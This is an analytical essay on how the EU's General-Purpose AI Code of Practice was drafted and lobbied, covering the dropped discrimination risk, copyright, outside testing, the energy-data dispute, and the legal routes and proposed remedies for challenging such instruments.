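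The chairs answered these comments collectively. They presented summaries to all participants after the working group meetings and published two sets of questions and answers and an explainer with the third draft. Participants could compare drafts to see whether their suggestions had been adopted, but a summary for 1,000 people could not cover what had happened to each comment.

Coordination was also difficult. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of individual participants but did not receive one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards. Many civil society groups had only one or two people to follow the whole process.

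### Separate workshops for model providers

The chairs also met model providers in separate workshops. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice* (2024) announced that the first would be held on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. A timeline in the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the fourth for late March 2025.

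The Commission's reason was that the code is addressed to these companies. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the AI Act itself gives them the leading role in drafting, so some of the inequality came from a text that the Parliament and the Council had approved. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement may have been a compromise, in which the AI Office included civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave the providers direct access.

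The workshops also had a practical justification, since independent experts may need to ask developers how long a test for dangerous capabilities takes, what it costs and whether they can finish it before a release. But this does not explain why other participants should not see a record of the discussion. The AI Office had promised to send everyone high-level minutes, and the European Commission repeated in December 2024 that they "will be shared", but participants told the two campaign groups that the minutes never arrived. The minutes might not have shown who asked for what anyway, because the workshops followed the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it.

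In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". They were outnumbered, since only a few dozen of the nearly 400 organisations approved by the AI Office were model providers. But the other 350 or so had no access to the providers' workshops, and 15 American companies made up nearly half of the reported list of organisations invited to those workshops. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, recalled that the organisers told the groups only minor changes were still possible.

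The campaign groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had received a partner award from Microsoft in late 2024. The second, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which works with several large model providers. The third, the think tank CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025.

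Insiders said the consultants mostly organised meetings and handled communications, but also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. The campaign groups gave no example of a slanted summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be a political problem.

Much of this account comes from anonymous interviews conducted by organisations that campaign against corporate lobbying. The Commission had not answered their questions by the time they published. Their evidence on the code's content is stronger because they obtained the companies' lobbying papers, which anyone can compare with the published drafts.

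### How discrimination left the list of systemic risks

Companies must assess and mitigate every systemic risk on the code's list. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, named six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. In the second draft, the chairs added a category of risks that companies only had to consider.

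Google and Microsoft then argued, in papers sent to national governments, that large-scale illegal discrimination belonged in the weaker category. Corporate Europe Observatory found that the two companies had used identical wording. The chairs moved discrimination to that category in the third draft. The table tracks this change and a copyright change that the two companies had also sought.

| Version | Large-scale illegal discrimination | Copyright checks on datasets from other parties |
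|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six systemic risks | "Copyright due diligence" |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Still a systemic risk, but a weaker category now exists | "Copyright due diligence" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | In the weaker category | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" |
| Final text, July 2025 | Not one of the four named risks, but companies must consider risks to fundamental rights when looking for others | No separate measure |

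The third draft provoked a protest from people who had negotiated the Act. In March 2025, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues told the Commission's technology chief that the negotiators had never intended to make the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, 2025). Seven of the eight signatories were current or former members of the Parliament, from four political groups. The eighth, Carme Artigas, had represented the Council in the negotiations.

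The signatories argued that the chairs had confused two legal questions, which models the systemic-risk rules cover and which risks their providers must assess. In their view, a model's capabilities can decide whether it is covered, but the provider of a covered model must assess every kind of systemic risk, whether or not it comes from those capabilities. They called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow an agreed law through a code. They also cited *Parliament v Council*, the case on sea-border patrols, for the rule that the legislature must make the essential choices. That case concerned binding rules, however, so it applies less clearly to a code that companies can decline to sign.

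The Act's wording supports both sides in part. It defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, a phrase the letter did not quote. Even a small, simple program can discriminate when it sorts job applications, so the chairs had some reason to doubt that discrimination meets this definition. But Recital 110 expressly says that systemic risks may include harmful bias and discrimination.

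In April, civil society participants answered the arguments for the third draft in a letter to the Commission, published as 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). One argument was that the draft followed safety frameworks many companies already used. The signatories replied that nearly all of those frameworks failed to deal meaningfully with human rights. Another was that firms building products on a model are better placed than the developer to prevent harm to people's rights. The signatories replied that such harm also depends on how the developer trains the model, and that the Act puts duties on the developer regardless of other firms' obligations.

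The letter also objected to making it optional to address child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. About nine months later, the Grok scandal made both urgent political issues.

The final text was a partial retreat, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls it a compromise. The text recognises five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, but the four specific risks it names are mostly traditional AI safety concerns: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies must always assess those four. They must also consider fundamental rights when looking for further systemic risks, but could conclude that discrimination is not one of them. Automated AI research was on the first list but is not among the four.

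### Copyright and outside testing

Copyright was the most contested part of the code. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, called it the "make or break" chapter. Google and Microsoft argued that the early drafts would reverse the burden of proof, because companies would have to prove they had complied with copyright law. In the third draft, the chairs replaced a due diligence duty for third-party datasets with "reasonable efforts" to obtain information, and in the final text they dropped the separate measure on those datasets.

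The European Writers' Council asked for a title-by-title list of the works used in training, because writers who do not know whether a company used their books cannot complain or check whether it respected an opt-out. The code does not require such a list. The writers' group also complained privately to the Commission about a "rushed procedure", and Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, walked out of the process.

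Rightsholders did gain a firmer commitment on complaints. In the first draft, the chairs only "encouraged" companies to name a contact person and set up a complaints procedure, but signatories to the final text commit to doing both. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, said the provisions on complaints and opt-outs had got worse.

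The history of outside testing is less clear-cut. Under the first draft, companies would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing a systemic-risk model. A participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had resisted external evaluation, though less strongly than the copyright measures. Civil society groups warned in their letter that under the third draft, outside assessors would examine only the risks a company had selected itself.

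The final code kept the requirement that signatories have qualified outside evaluators test the model, except when the model is at least as safe as a suitable comparison model or signatories cannot find evaluators despite an early search. These exceptions could excuse a company from outside testing altogether. But the first draft was vague about how much testing would be "sufficient" and asked participants when outside assessment before release would be appropriate. The final provision is therefore narrower in some respects and easier to enforce in others.

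### Why a match does not prove influence

The change on discrimination is consistent with successful lobbying, but the chairs could have made it without lobbying. In the first draft, before Google and Microsoft commented on the second, the chairs had already asked participants what should count as a systemic risk. They received 336 submissions on the second draft, and other participants may have made the same request or given better reasons for it.

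Companies asked for many changes, and citing only those the chairs granted will also make the companies look more powerful than they were. A fairer test would list every request from each group and compare the groups' success rates. Even this would not show whether the chairs made a change because of a good argument or a threat.

The appointment rules offered some protection against capture. The AI Office did not pay the chairs, and it required them to have no financial interest that could affect their independence and to declare any interests related to the code. Simple self-interest is therefore unlikely to explain the changes, but even an independent drafter has reason to worry that companies won't sign.

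The companies knew that their signatures mattered. Before the drafting began, CCIA (2024) warned that both the procedure and the content had to be "attractive", or model providers might rely on their own compliance methods. A civil society representative told the campaign groups that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, and that the drafters would therefore concede enough to get them. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argued that some people in the EU had made signatures the measure of success, which let companies weaken the text by threatening not to sign.

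This explanation is more convincing than one based on the workshops alone because it does not depend on what anyone said in private. It would apply to any voluntary code whose sponsor needs the largest companies to join.

### Industry's objections and pressure from Washington

Industry had the opposite complaint about the code. In a confidential paper on the second draft, Meta called it "regulatory overreach". Google and Microsoft wrote that the requirements went beyond the Act. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an anonymous paper in the German parliament's lobby register, described the working groups as "led by members of civil society", although many civil society groups thought the same chairs were giving too much away to industry. CCIA said the final text still imposed a "disproportionate burden", according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's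 Provisions* (2025).

Like the companies, a legal scholar argued in Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum on constitutional law, that the third draft exceeded the duties in the Act and that the drafting process conflicted with EU procedural rules. The Act's negotiators thought the same draft did too little. Both criticisms could be partly right, because the draft listed few mandatory risks but set demanding procedures for dealing with them.

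Each side had a reason to complain whatever the text contained, so complaints from both do not show that the chairs found the right balance. In February 2025, five months before the final version existed, Meta announced that it would not sign, so its refusal is weak evidence about the quality of that version.

The American government supported the companies. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that EU regulation could "kill" AI. The US Mission to the EU later sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, Kroet reported in April. According to the campaign groups' summary of a Bloomberg report, the Mission called the code excessively burdensome and pressed for a pause in implementing the Act. The Commission did not grant the pause.

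The letter is unlikely to explain the change on discrimination, because news of it came more than a month after the third draft. But American pressure had started earlier. Fortune (2025) reported in March that leading American AI companies had stepped up their lobbying against parts of the Act, and linked the negotiators' protest to that lobbying and to pressure from the Trump administration. Because the companies and the government were asking for much the same thing, it is difficult to say which had more effect on the Commission.

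### The version that few people saw

The final text appeared 102 days after comments on the third draft closed, with no public draft in between. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote on 30 June that the Commission had met bilaterally with a few leading American companies and given them exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had retired as a senior Commission official that year, and Oueslati worked for The Future Society, which had signed the civil society letter.

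In July a cross-party group of members of the Parliament made a similar complaint to the Commission. Andrews reports that they objected to the last-minute removal of public transparency measures and to weaker provisions on risk assessment. They said most providers had "reportedly" received the full final draft, while the Parliament had not been consulted on such significant changes.

The published texts confirm that the transparency commitment became weaker. In the first draft, companies would publish their safety frameworks and their reports on each model, with redactions where necessary. Under the final code, they publish only summaries, and only as far as needed to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The texts don't show who asked for the change. Dawn reported that EU officials denied that industry pressure had weakened the code.

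Exclusive access to a late draft is more serious than the workshops. The AI Office had announced the workshops in advance, and other participants could respond to the next public draft. The evidence for the exclusive access is second-hand, but if the reports are correct, the companies could object to particular sentences that their critics had not seen.

Benifei and Michael McNamara, who co-chaired the Parliament's working group on the Act, nevertheless welcomed the final code on 16 July. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025) reports that they acknowledged the lobbying and geopolitical pressure but thought the text balanced industry's concerns with those of civil society. MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025) quotes them calling it a "compromise that retains core protections".

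Both men had also joined the complaint about the last-minute changes, but they could object to how the text was finished and still want companies to follow it. Benifei said that the Act's drafters had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final draft, and that model providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse for failing to uphold the code. The return of fundamental rights to the code after the March letter fits his account of what the drafters secured, but it is the same kind of evidence as the match between the third draft and the companies' papers.

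### How the Act's own negotiations compare

Companies lobbied just as hard over the statute. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) found that technology companies had disproportionate and often top-level access during the 2023 negotiations, and argued that these companies had largely blocked stronger requirements for the models behind modern chatbots. The group later described how, in a 36-hour session that December, negotiators weakened most of the binding duties on general-purpose models and left important safeguards to the code.

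The same groups repeated the charge when the Commission proposed to amend its digital laws. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compared the Digital Omnibus proposals with the positions of large technology companies and found similarities. This method has the same limits as the groups' work on the code. The companies can afford to follow every kind of text. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*.

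In some ways the code was drafted more openly than the Act. Hundreds of outsiders commented on drafts of the code, whereas outsiders take no part in trilogues and usually cannot see the working texts. This openness also lets researchers trace the clause on discrimination from one version to the next.

The Act had two advantages. Its negotiators answered to the Parliament and the Council, which both had to vote on the result. They also did not need to worry about which companies would sign it, because companies cannot opt out of a statute.

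## Who can check, overturn or compel these instruments

A company that objects to a delegated act can ask the EU's General Court to annul it, as Dyson did. If it objects to a guideline, it usually has to wait until an authority relies on the guideline against it. If it objects to a code of practice, it may not find a court willing to review the text. Critics see an accountability gap because fewer people can challenge the less formal instruments. The gap is widest for people whom no authority will fine, such as a novelist who thinks the code's copyright chapter is too weak.

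Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, national governments, the Parliament and the Council can seek the annulment of any binding EU act within two months. A company or individual must also show that the act affects them directly and, in many cases, that it singles them out. The article excludes recommendations and opinions, so nobody can bring a direct action against them.

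### Non-binding texts in the EU courts

The Court of Justice described the effect of non-binding texts in *Grimaldi* (C-322/88) in 1989. Salvatore Grimaldi, who had worked in Belgium, wanted compensation for a hand condition that was not on the Belgian list of occupational diseases, and he relied on Commission recommendations about which diseases to cover. The Court held that the recommendations gave him no enforceable right, but that national courts must take recommendations into account, especially when these help to interpret national law or supplement binding EU rules. It added that a national court can ask the Court of Justice about any act of an EU institution, binding or not.

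In *Belgium v Commission* (C-16/16 P), Belgium directly challenged a 2014 Commission recommendation on protecting consumers who gamble online. According to *EU Recommendations and Judicial Review*, Belgium called it "a hidden directive" because governments' duty to cooperate with the EU would require them to do their best to comply. The General Court dismissed the case, and the Court of Justice upheld that decision in 2018. However, the Court of Justice left open an exception for texts that are recommendations in name but binding in substance.

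The third case began on 8 November 2017, when the French Banking Federation went to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, over European Banking Authority guidelines on how banks design and sell retail products. Formally, the federation challenged a notice in which ACPR, the French banking supervisor, had said that it complied with the guidelines, as ACPR's *The Court of Justice of the European Union validates* (2021) explains. The Conseil d'État referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the EU. In *Fédération bancaire française (FBF) v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021), that court found that the guidelines were not binding, partly because they used "should", as the Oxford Faculty of Law (2022) notes. Nobody could therefore seek their annulment directly, but the court could still review their validity at a national court's request, and it upheld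 them.

The Court can therefore declare a text invalid even when the text has too little legal force to be annulled. According to a summary by the Court of Justice of the EU, Michal Bobek, the Advocate General in *FBF*, had pointed out that the Court's earlier judgments were logically inconsistent. The commentary *Case C-911/19 Fédération Bancaire Française* calls the Court's final reasoning "rather ambiguous".

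The indirect route can succeed, however. In *BT*, another 2021 case that Gentile (2021) examines alongside *FBF*, the Court declared part of a banking recommendation invalid after a depositor sued in Bulgaria. But the route depends on the national court referring the case. Quelhas's *The hazards of ESAs guidelines judicial review* reports that the French federation later brought a second case against the guidelines, and this time the Conseil d'État did not refer it.

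The national route also requires a national measure to challenge. The French banks could challenge their supervisor's notice. A provider of general-purpose models has no equivalent because the Commission itself enforces the rules for those models, so the provider would normally have to wait for a Commission decision and contest it in the General Court. The national route is more useful for the transparency duties on chatbots and deepfakes, which national authorities mostly enforce. A broadcaster fined for an unlabelled video could ask a national judge to refer a question about the Commission's guidelines to the EU Court of Justice.

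### Standards written by private bodies

Private bodies write harmonised standards, but the EU Court of Justice has treated them as law. In *James Elliott* (C-613/14), a contractor sued the supplier of crushed stone containing pyrite, which it blamed for cracks in a Dublin building. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the European standard for such stone. In 2016 the Court said it could, because the standard was part of EU law. The Commission had requested the standard and supervised its development, and publishing its reference in the Official Journal gave products that met it a presumption of conformity. The ruling did not oblige the Irish court to decide the contract dispute by the standard.

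The Court then considered whether the public could read these texts without paying. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, partly to protect the standards bodies' copyright. In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), the Court ruled against the Commission in March 2024. It found an overriding public interest in letting people see the standards because they were part of EU law.

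The ruling gives people a strong argument for access to the AI standards once the Official Journal cites them, but no right to see how a committee reached its wording. For that, they have to rely on weaker means, such as the European Ombudsman. Her mandate covers EU institutions but not private standards bodies, so she addressed her November request on AI standards to the Commission.

### Whether the same reasoning reaches a code of practice

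The argument for treating the code like a standard is that it depends heavily on the Commission. The AI Act provides for codes, the AI Office organised the drafting, and the Commission found the result adequate. Providers can rely on the code to show that they comply. Even the Commission's published study of Commitment 8 applies general principles of EU law to the text, including proportionality and *effet utile*, which means reading a rule so that it works in practice.

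The opposing case is that the code lacks the legal effect that mattered in *James Elliott*, a presumption of conformity, and that companies choose whether to sign it. Reading a text for its wording and purpose does not make it law, since lawyers read contracts the same way. The Parliament and the Council also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity, which suggests they wanted codes to stay informal.

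A challenger could instead contest the Commission's finding that the code is adequate. The General Court (2019) set a discouraging precedent when it refused to review Commission comments on a draft telecoms measure because they were not an act open to challenge. The comparison is imperfect because those comments were one step towards a national regulator's decision, whereas the finding of adequacy lets providers rely on the code.

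The Court would probably agree to interpret the code if a national judge asked, because a refusal would leave each country to read it differently. It is less likely to hold that the code is part of EU law in the way a harmonised standard is. The difference hardly matters for public access, since the code is free to read. People can request the minutes of the providers' workshops under the EU's access-to-documents rules, but these are drafting records, which *Public.Resource.Org* did not cover.

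### A fine based on the code

Suppose a developer that refused to sign the code learns that its model helped cause a serious and irreversible disruption of a power grid. The developer reports the incident after five days. The code allows two days to report such an incident, while Article 55 of the Act requires only a report "without undue delay". The AI Office treats the report as late, and the Commission fines the company.

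The company could first object before the fine, because the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. Access to the case file may be awkward, since only outside advisers could inspect it on the company's behalf under the draft procedural rules described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). Six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit on fines, so the company could remain at risk of a fine for up to a maximum of ten years.

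After the decision, the company would have two months to bring an action in the General Court. National courts cannot annul a Commission decision. The company could make several arguments there:

- **Wrong legal test.** The code does not bind a non-signatory, so the Commission has to prove undue delay under Article 55. A decision that went straight from "more than two days" to "breach" would contain an error of law.
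- **Unequal treatment.** If a signatory had also taken five days in similar circumstances and escaped a fine, the Commission would need a good reason for the difference.
- **Illegality of the underlying text.** A company contesting a decision can argue that a general act behind it is unlawful, and the EU courts have accepted such arguments against the Commission's guidelines on cartel fines.
- **The amount.** The Court can cancel or reduce the fine, but it can also increase it.

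The first argument is the best one, but a careful Commission could avoid the error by explaining why a competent developer would have reported sooner and citing the code only as evidence that two days is feasible. That evidence would be hard to dismiss, because 21 companies have signed up to the whole code. The company would then need facts of its own, for instance that it took four days to establish that its model was involved. That might settle the case, because even the code's deadline runs only from when a company knows its model was involved.

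The company would gain less by challenging the code itself. Because the chairs wrote the code, the company might have to challenge the finding that it is adequate. Winning would not help much if the Commission had proved a breach of Article 55 without relying on the code.

Suppose the Commission decides five days was acceptable and imposes no fine. Customers who lost power could sue the developer for damages in a national court and cite the code as evidence of good practice, but they could not make the General Court review the Commission's decision. Firms that build products on a model have a right to complain to the AI Office about its provider, but the Act does not entitle them to a particular outcome. Companies that think a rule is too strict therefore have better access to the courts than people who think it is too lax.

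### The missing energy data

A dispute over energy consumption shows what recourse remains for someone who thinks a code is too weak. According to *Energy and resource efficiency*, published by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, providers who do not know the energy figure they must document for a model can base it on the computing resources used. The code contains an exemption for missing energy data.

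Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act throughout its passage, called the code of practice's treatment of energy consumption a loophole that violated the Act. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*, reported on 29 July 2025 that Lagodinsky wanted the Commission to fix the loophole when it assessed the code. The Commission approved the code three days later.

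Lagodinsky then complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 30 October in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*. Anjinho opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. The Commission's position was that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate and could not amend it, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. Anjinho asked the Commission to address the energy requirements and explain why it could not assess individual parts. She also asked how it would decide whether to give the code general validity, but the Omnibus abolished that power before she had finished her inquiry.

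The Commission was right that the Act gives it no power to rewrite a code. But its position left nobody responsible for a bad clause, because the chairs had finished their work and the companies were following a text the Commission had approved. The Commission could have withheld approval until the chairs corrected the clause, but the duties were due to start on 2 August, so companies would have begun without an approved code.

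Anjinho closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026, almost a year after the complaint, and the code's text did not change. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) announced the result, which was an encouragement to the Commission.

Meanwhile, the Commission had asked AI developers in April to contribute to a study on energy use, with answers due by 15 May (MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026)). Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the study is meant to support a measurement framework for the Act and a possible energy label.

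An Ombudsman cannot annul a text or order anyone to write one, but institutions usually cooperate. The European Ombudsman reported an overall acceptance rate of 82% for 2024. If the Commission resists, she can do little more than publish her criticism. In May 2026 she confirmed a finding of maladministration against the Commission for refusing to assess individually whether it could release a report on risks at the social network X. The inquiry had begun in September 2024 (Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*).

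Another route is the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. The journalism group Lighthouse Reports used it to complain that EU rules keep the energy and water use of individual data centres secret (Stanciuc, 2026, *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use*). This route is open only for environmental matters, so it would not help someone worried about cyberattacks or discrimination.

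### Suing the Commission for failing to act

Article 265 of the treaty allows a court to rule that an institution has unlawfully failed to act. The claimant must first call on the institution to act. If the institution has not stated its position after two months, the claimant has two more months to sue. Governments and other EU institutions can sue over any failure to act that breaches the treaties. Companies and individuals can sue only over an act that the institution should have addressed to them or that would concern them in much the same way. They cannot sue over a missing recommendation or opinion.

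Sweden used this procedure when the Commission failed to adopt a delegated act on time. An EU law on biocides, such as insecticides and disinfectants, required the Commission to set criteria by 13 December 2013 for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline, saying it first needed to assess the economic impact. In *Sweden v Commission* (T-521/14), the General Court ruled in December 2015 that the Commission had broken the law, because the duty was clear and the deadline did not depend on such an assessment. The judgment came about 17 months after Sweden sued. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, almost four years late.

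The wording of each power in the AI Act therefore matters. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts on overlapping product rules by 2 August 2027, while for the codes in Annex XIV, the wording in the European Parliament and Council's text is only that it is "empowered" to do so. A government that sued over a breach of the first provision would probably win. If the case took as long as Sweden's, though, the judgment would arrive in early 2029, several months after the duties for these products begin.

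A suit to force an update of the compute threshold would be harder to win, because the duty to update it applies only "when necessary" and has no deadline. A claimant would have to show that the need was so obvious that the Commission had no choice but to act. The Commission's 2025 remark that the number should change over time would help a little, but a court is unlikely to find that the Commission had to act while experts disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. A suit over energy measurement would be weaker still, because the Act only "empowers" the Commission to set the methods by delegated act.

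The Parliament could also sue, and it has political tools such as hearings and its influence over the budget. Its power to veto delegated acts doesn't help when the Commission has not adopted one.

### Remedies and what they would cost in time

The main proposals would add different amounts of delay. The estimates below use the durations of the first code, the Omnibus and the delegated-act procedure.

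| Remedy | How it would work | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | The Commission explains each contested choice when it approves a text | Probably days or weeks |
| Mandatory review date | The Commission must decide by a fixed date whether to update a text | No delay to the existing text, but regular staff work |
| Parliamentary vote on codes | The Parliament or the Council can block a code before it takes effect | Three months on the model of delegated acts |
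| Sunset clause | A text lapses on a fixed date unless someone renews it | Up to 283 days per renewal if redrafting is as slow as drafting was |
| Automatic indexing | A threshold changes each year by a formula | 17 weeks by delegated act, or about 250 days by statute, then nothing |

Published reasons would have helped in the energy dispute. If the Commission had been required to explain in August 2025 why the exemption was compatible with the Act, Lagodinsky could have tested its explanation, and Anjinho would not have had to start by asking for one. The risk is that such explanations become long and defensive, as in the United States, where agencies write them under the threat of losing in court.

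Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies should also disclose their reasoning. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, treating the model as capable of any dangerous task it declined. This cautious choice reflects a judgement about which mistake is worse, but Lena notes that OpenAI's document does not distinguish it from a technical choice. She proposes that the next revision of the code include a public list, kept by the AI Office, of the points where such judgements arise. Companies would have to say what they decided at each point but could still decide as they liked. The AI Office could compile a first version from documents already public.

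A review date is a small burden, and it can make inaction easier to challenge in court. *Sweden v Commission* depended on a fixed deadline. If Article 51 required the Commission to publish a reasoned decision on the threshold every year, a government could sue over a missed date without proving that the threshold was wrong. The Commission could still leave the threshold unchanged, but it would have to explain why. The two-year review promised for the code is weaker because the Commission set that commitment itself.

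A vote on codes would address the complaint that no elected body approved the two-day deadline or the list of systemic risks. If the three-month objection period for delegated acts had applied to the final code of 10 July 2025, it would have ended on 10 October, 69 days after the duties began. Companies would have started meeting those duties without knowing whether the code would be vetoed. The delay would not have postponed any fines, because the Commission could not yet impose them. The Parliament might rarely use its veto, but members could have demanded changes to the last version before it took effect. A vote would also make a voluntary code look more like law and put more pressure on companies that refuse to sign.

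Sunset clauses force a decision, but if a code lapsed before its replacement was ready, companies would lose a recognised way to show compliance with statutory duties that still applied. Companies that wanted weaker terms could also gain from delay as the expiry date approached. If a code expired every two years, redrafting it at the original speed would take almost 40% of each cycle. A sunset clause on the compute threshold would be riskier, because the threshold's expiry would remove the presumption that brings most of the largest models under the heavier duties.

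Indexing avoids repeated decisions, but the result depends heavily on the rate. Suppose the threshold had started at 10^25 operations when the Act entered into force in August 2024. If it had grown fivefold a year, in line with the training compute of leading language models, it would now be about 4.3 × 10^26. That is just below the largest training run known to Epoch AI, so the presumption would cover very few models. If it had doubled each year, it would be about 5 × 10^25, or one-tenth of the largest run, which is the relative threshold Erben and colleagues suggested as an example. The Commission might be able to adopt a formula under its existing power to amend the threshold. However, a formula that set the law's scope for years ahead would be open to the objection that only the Parliament and the Council can make such an essential choice.
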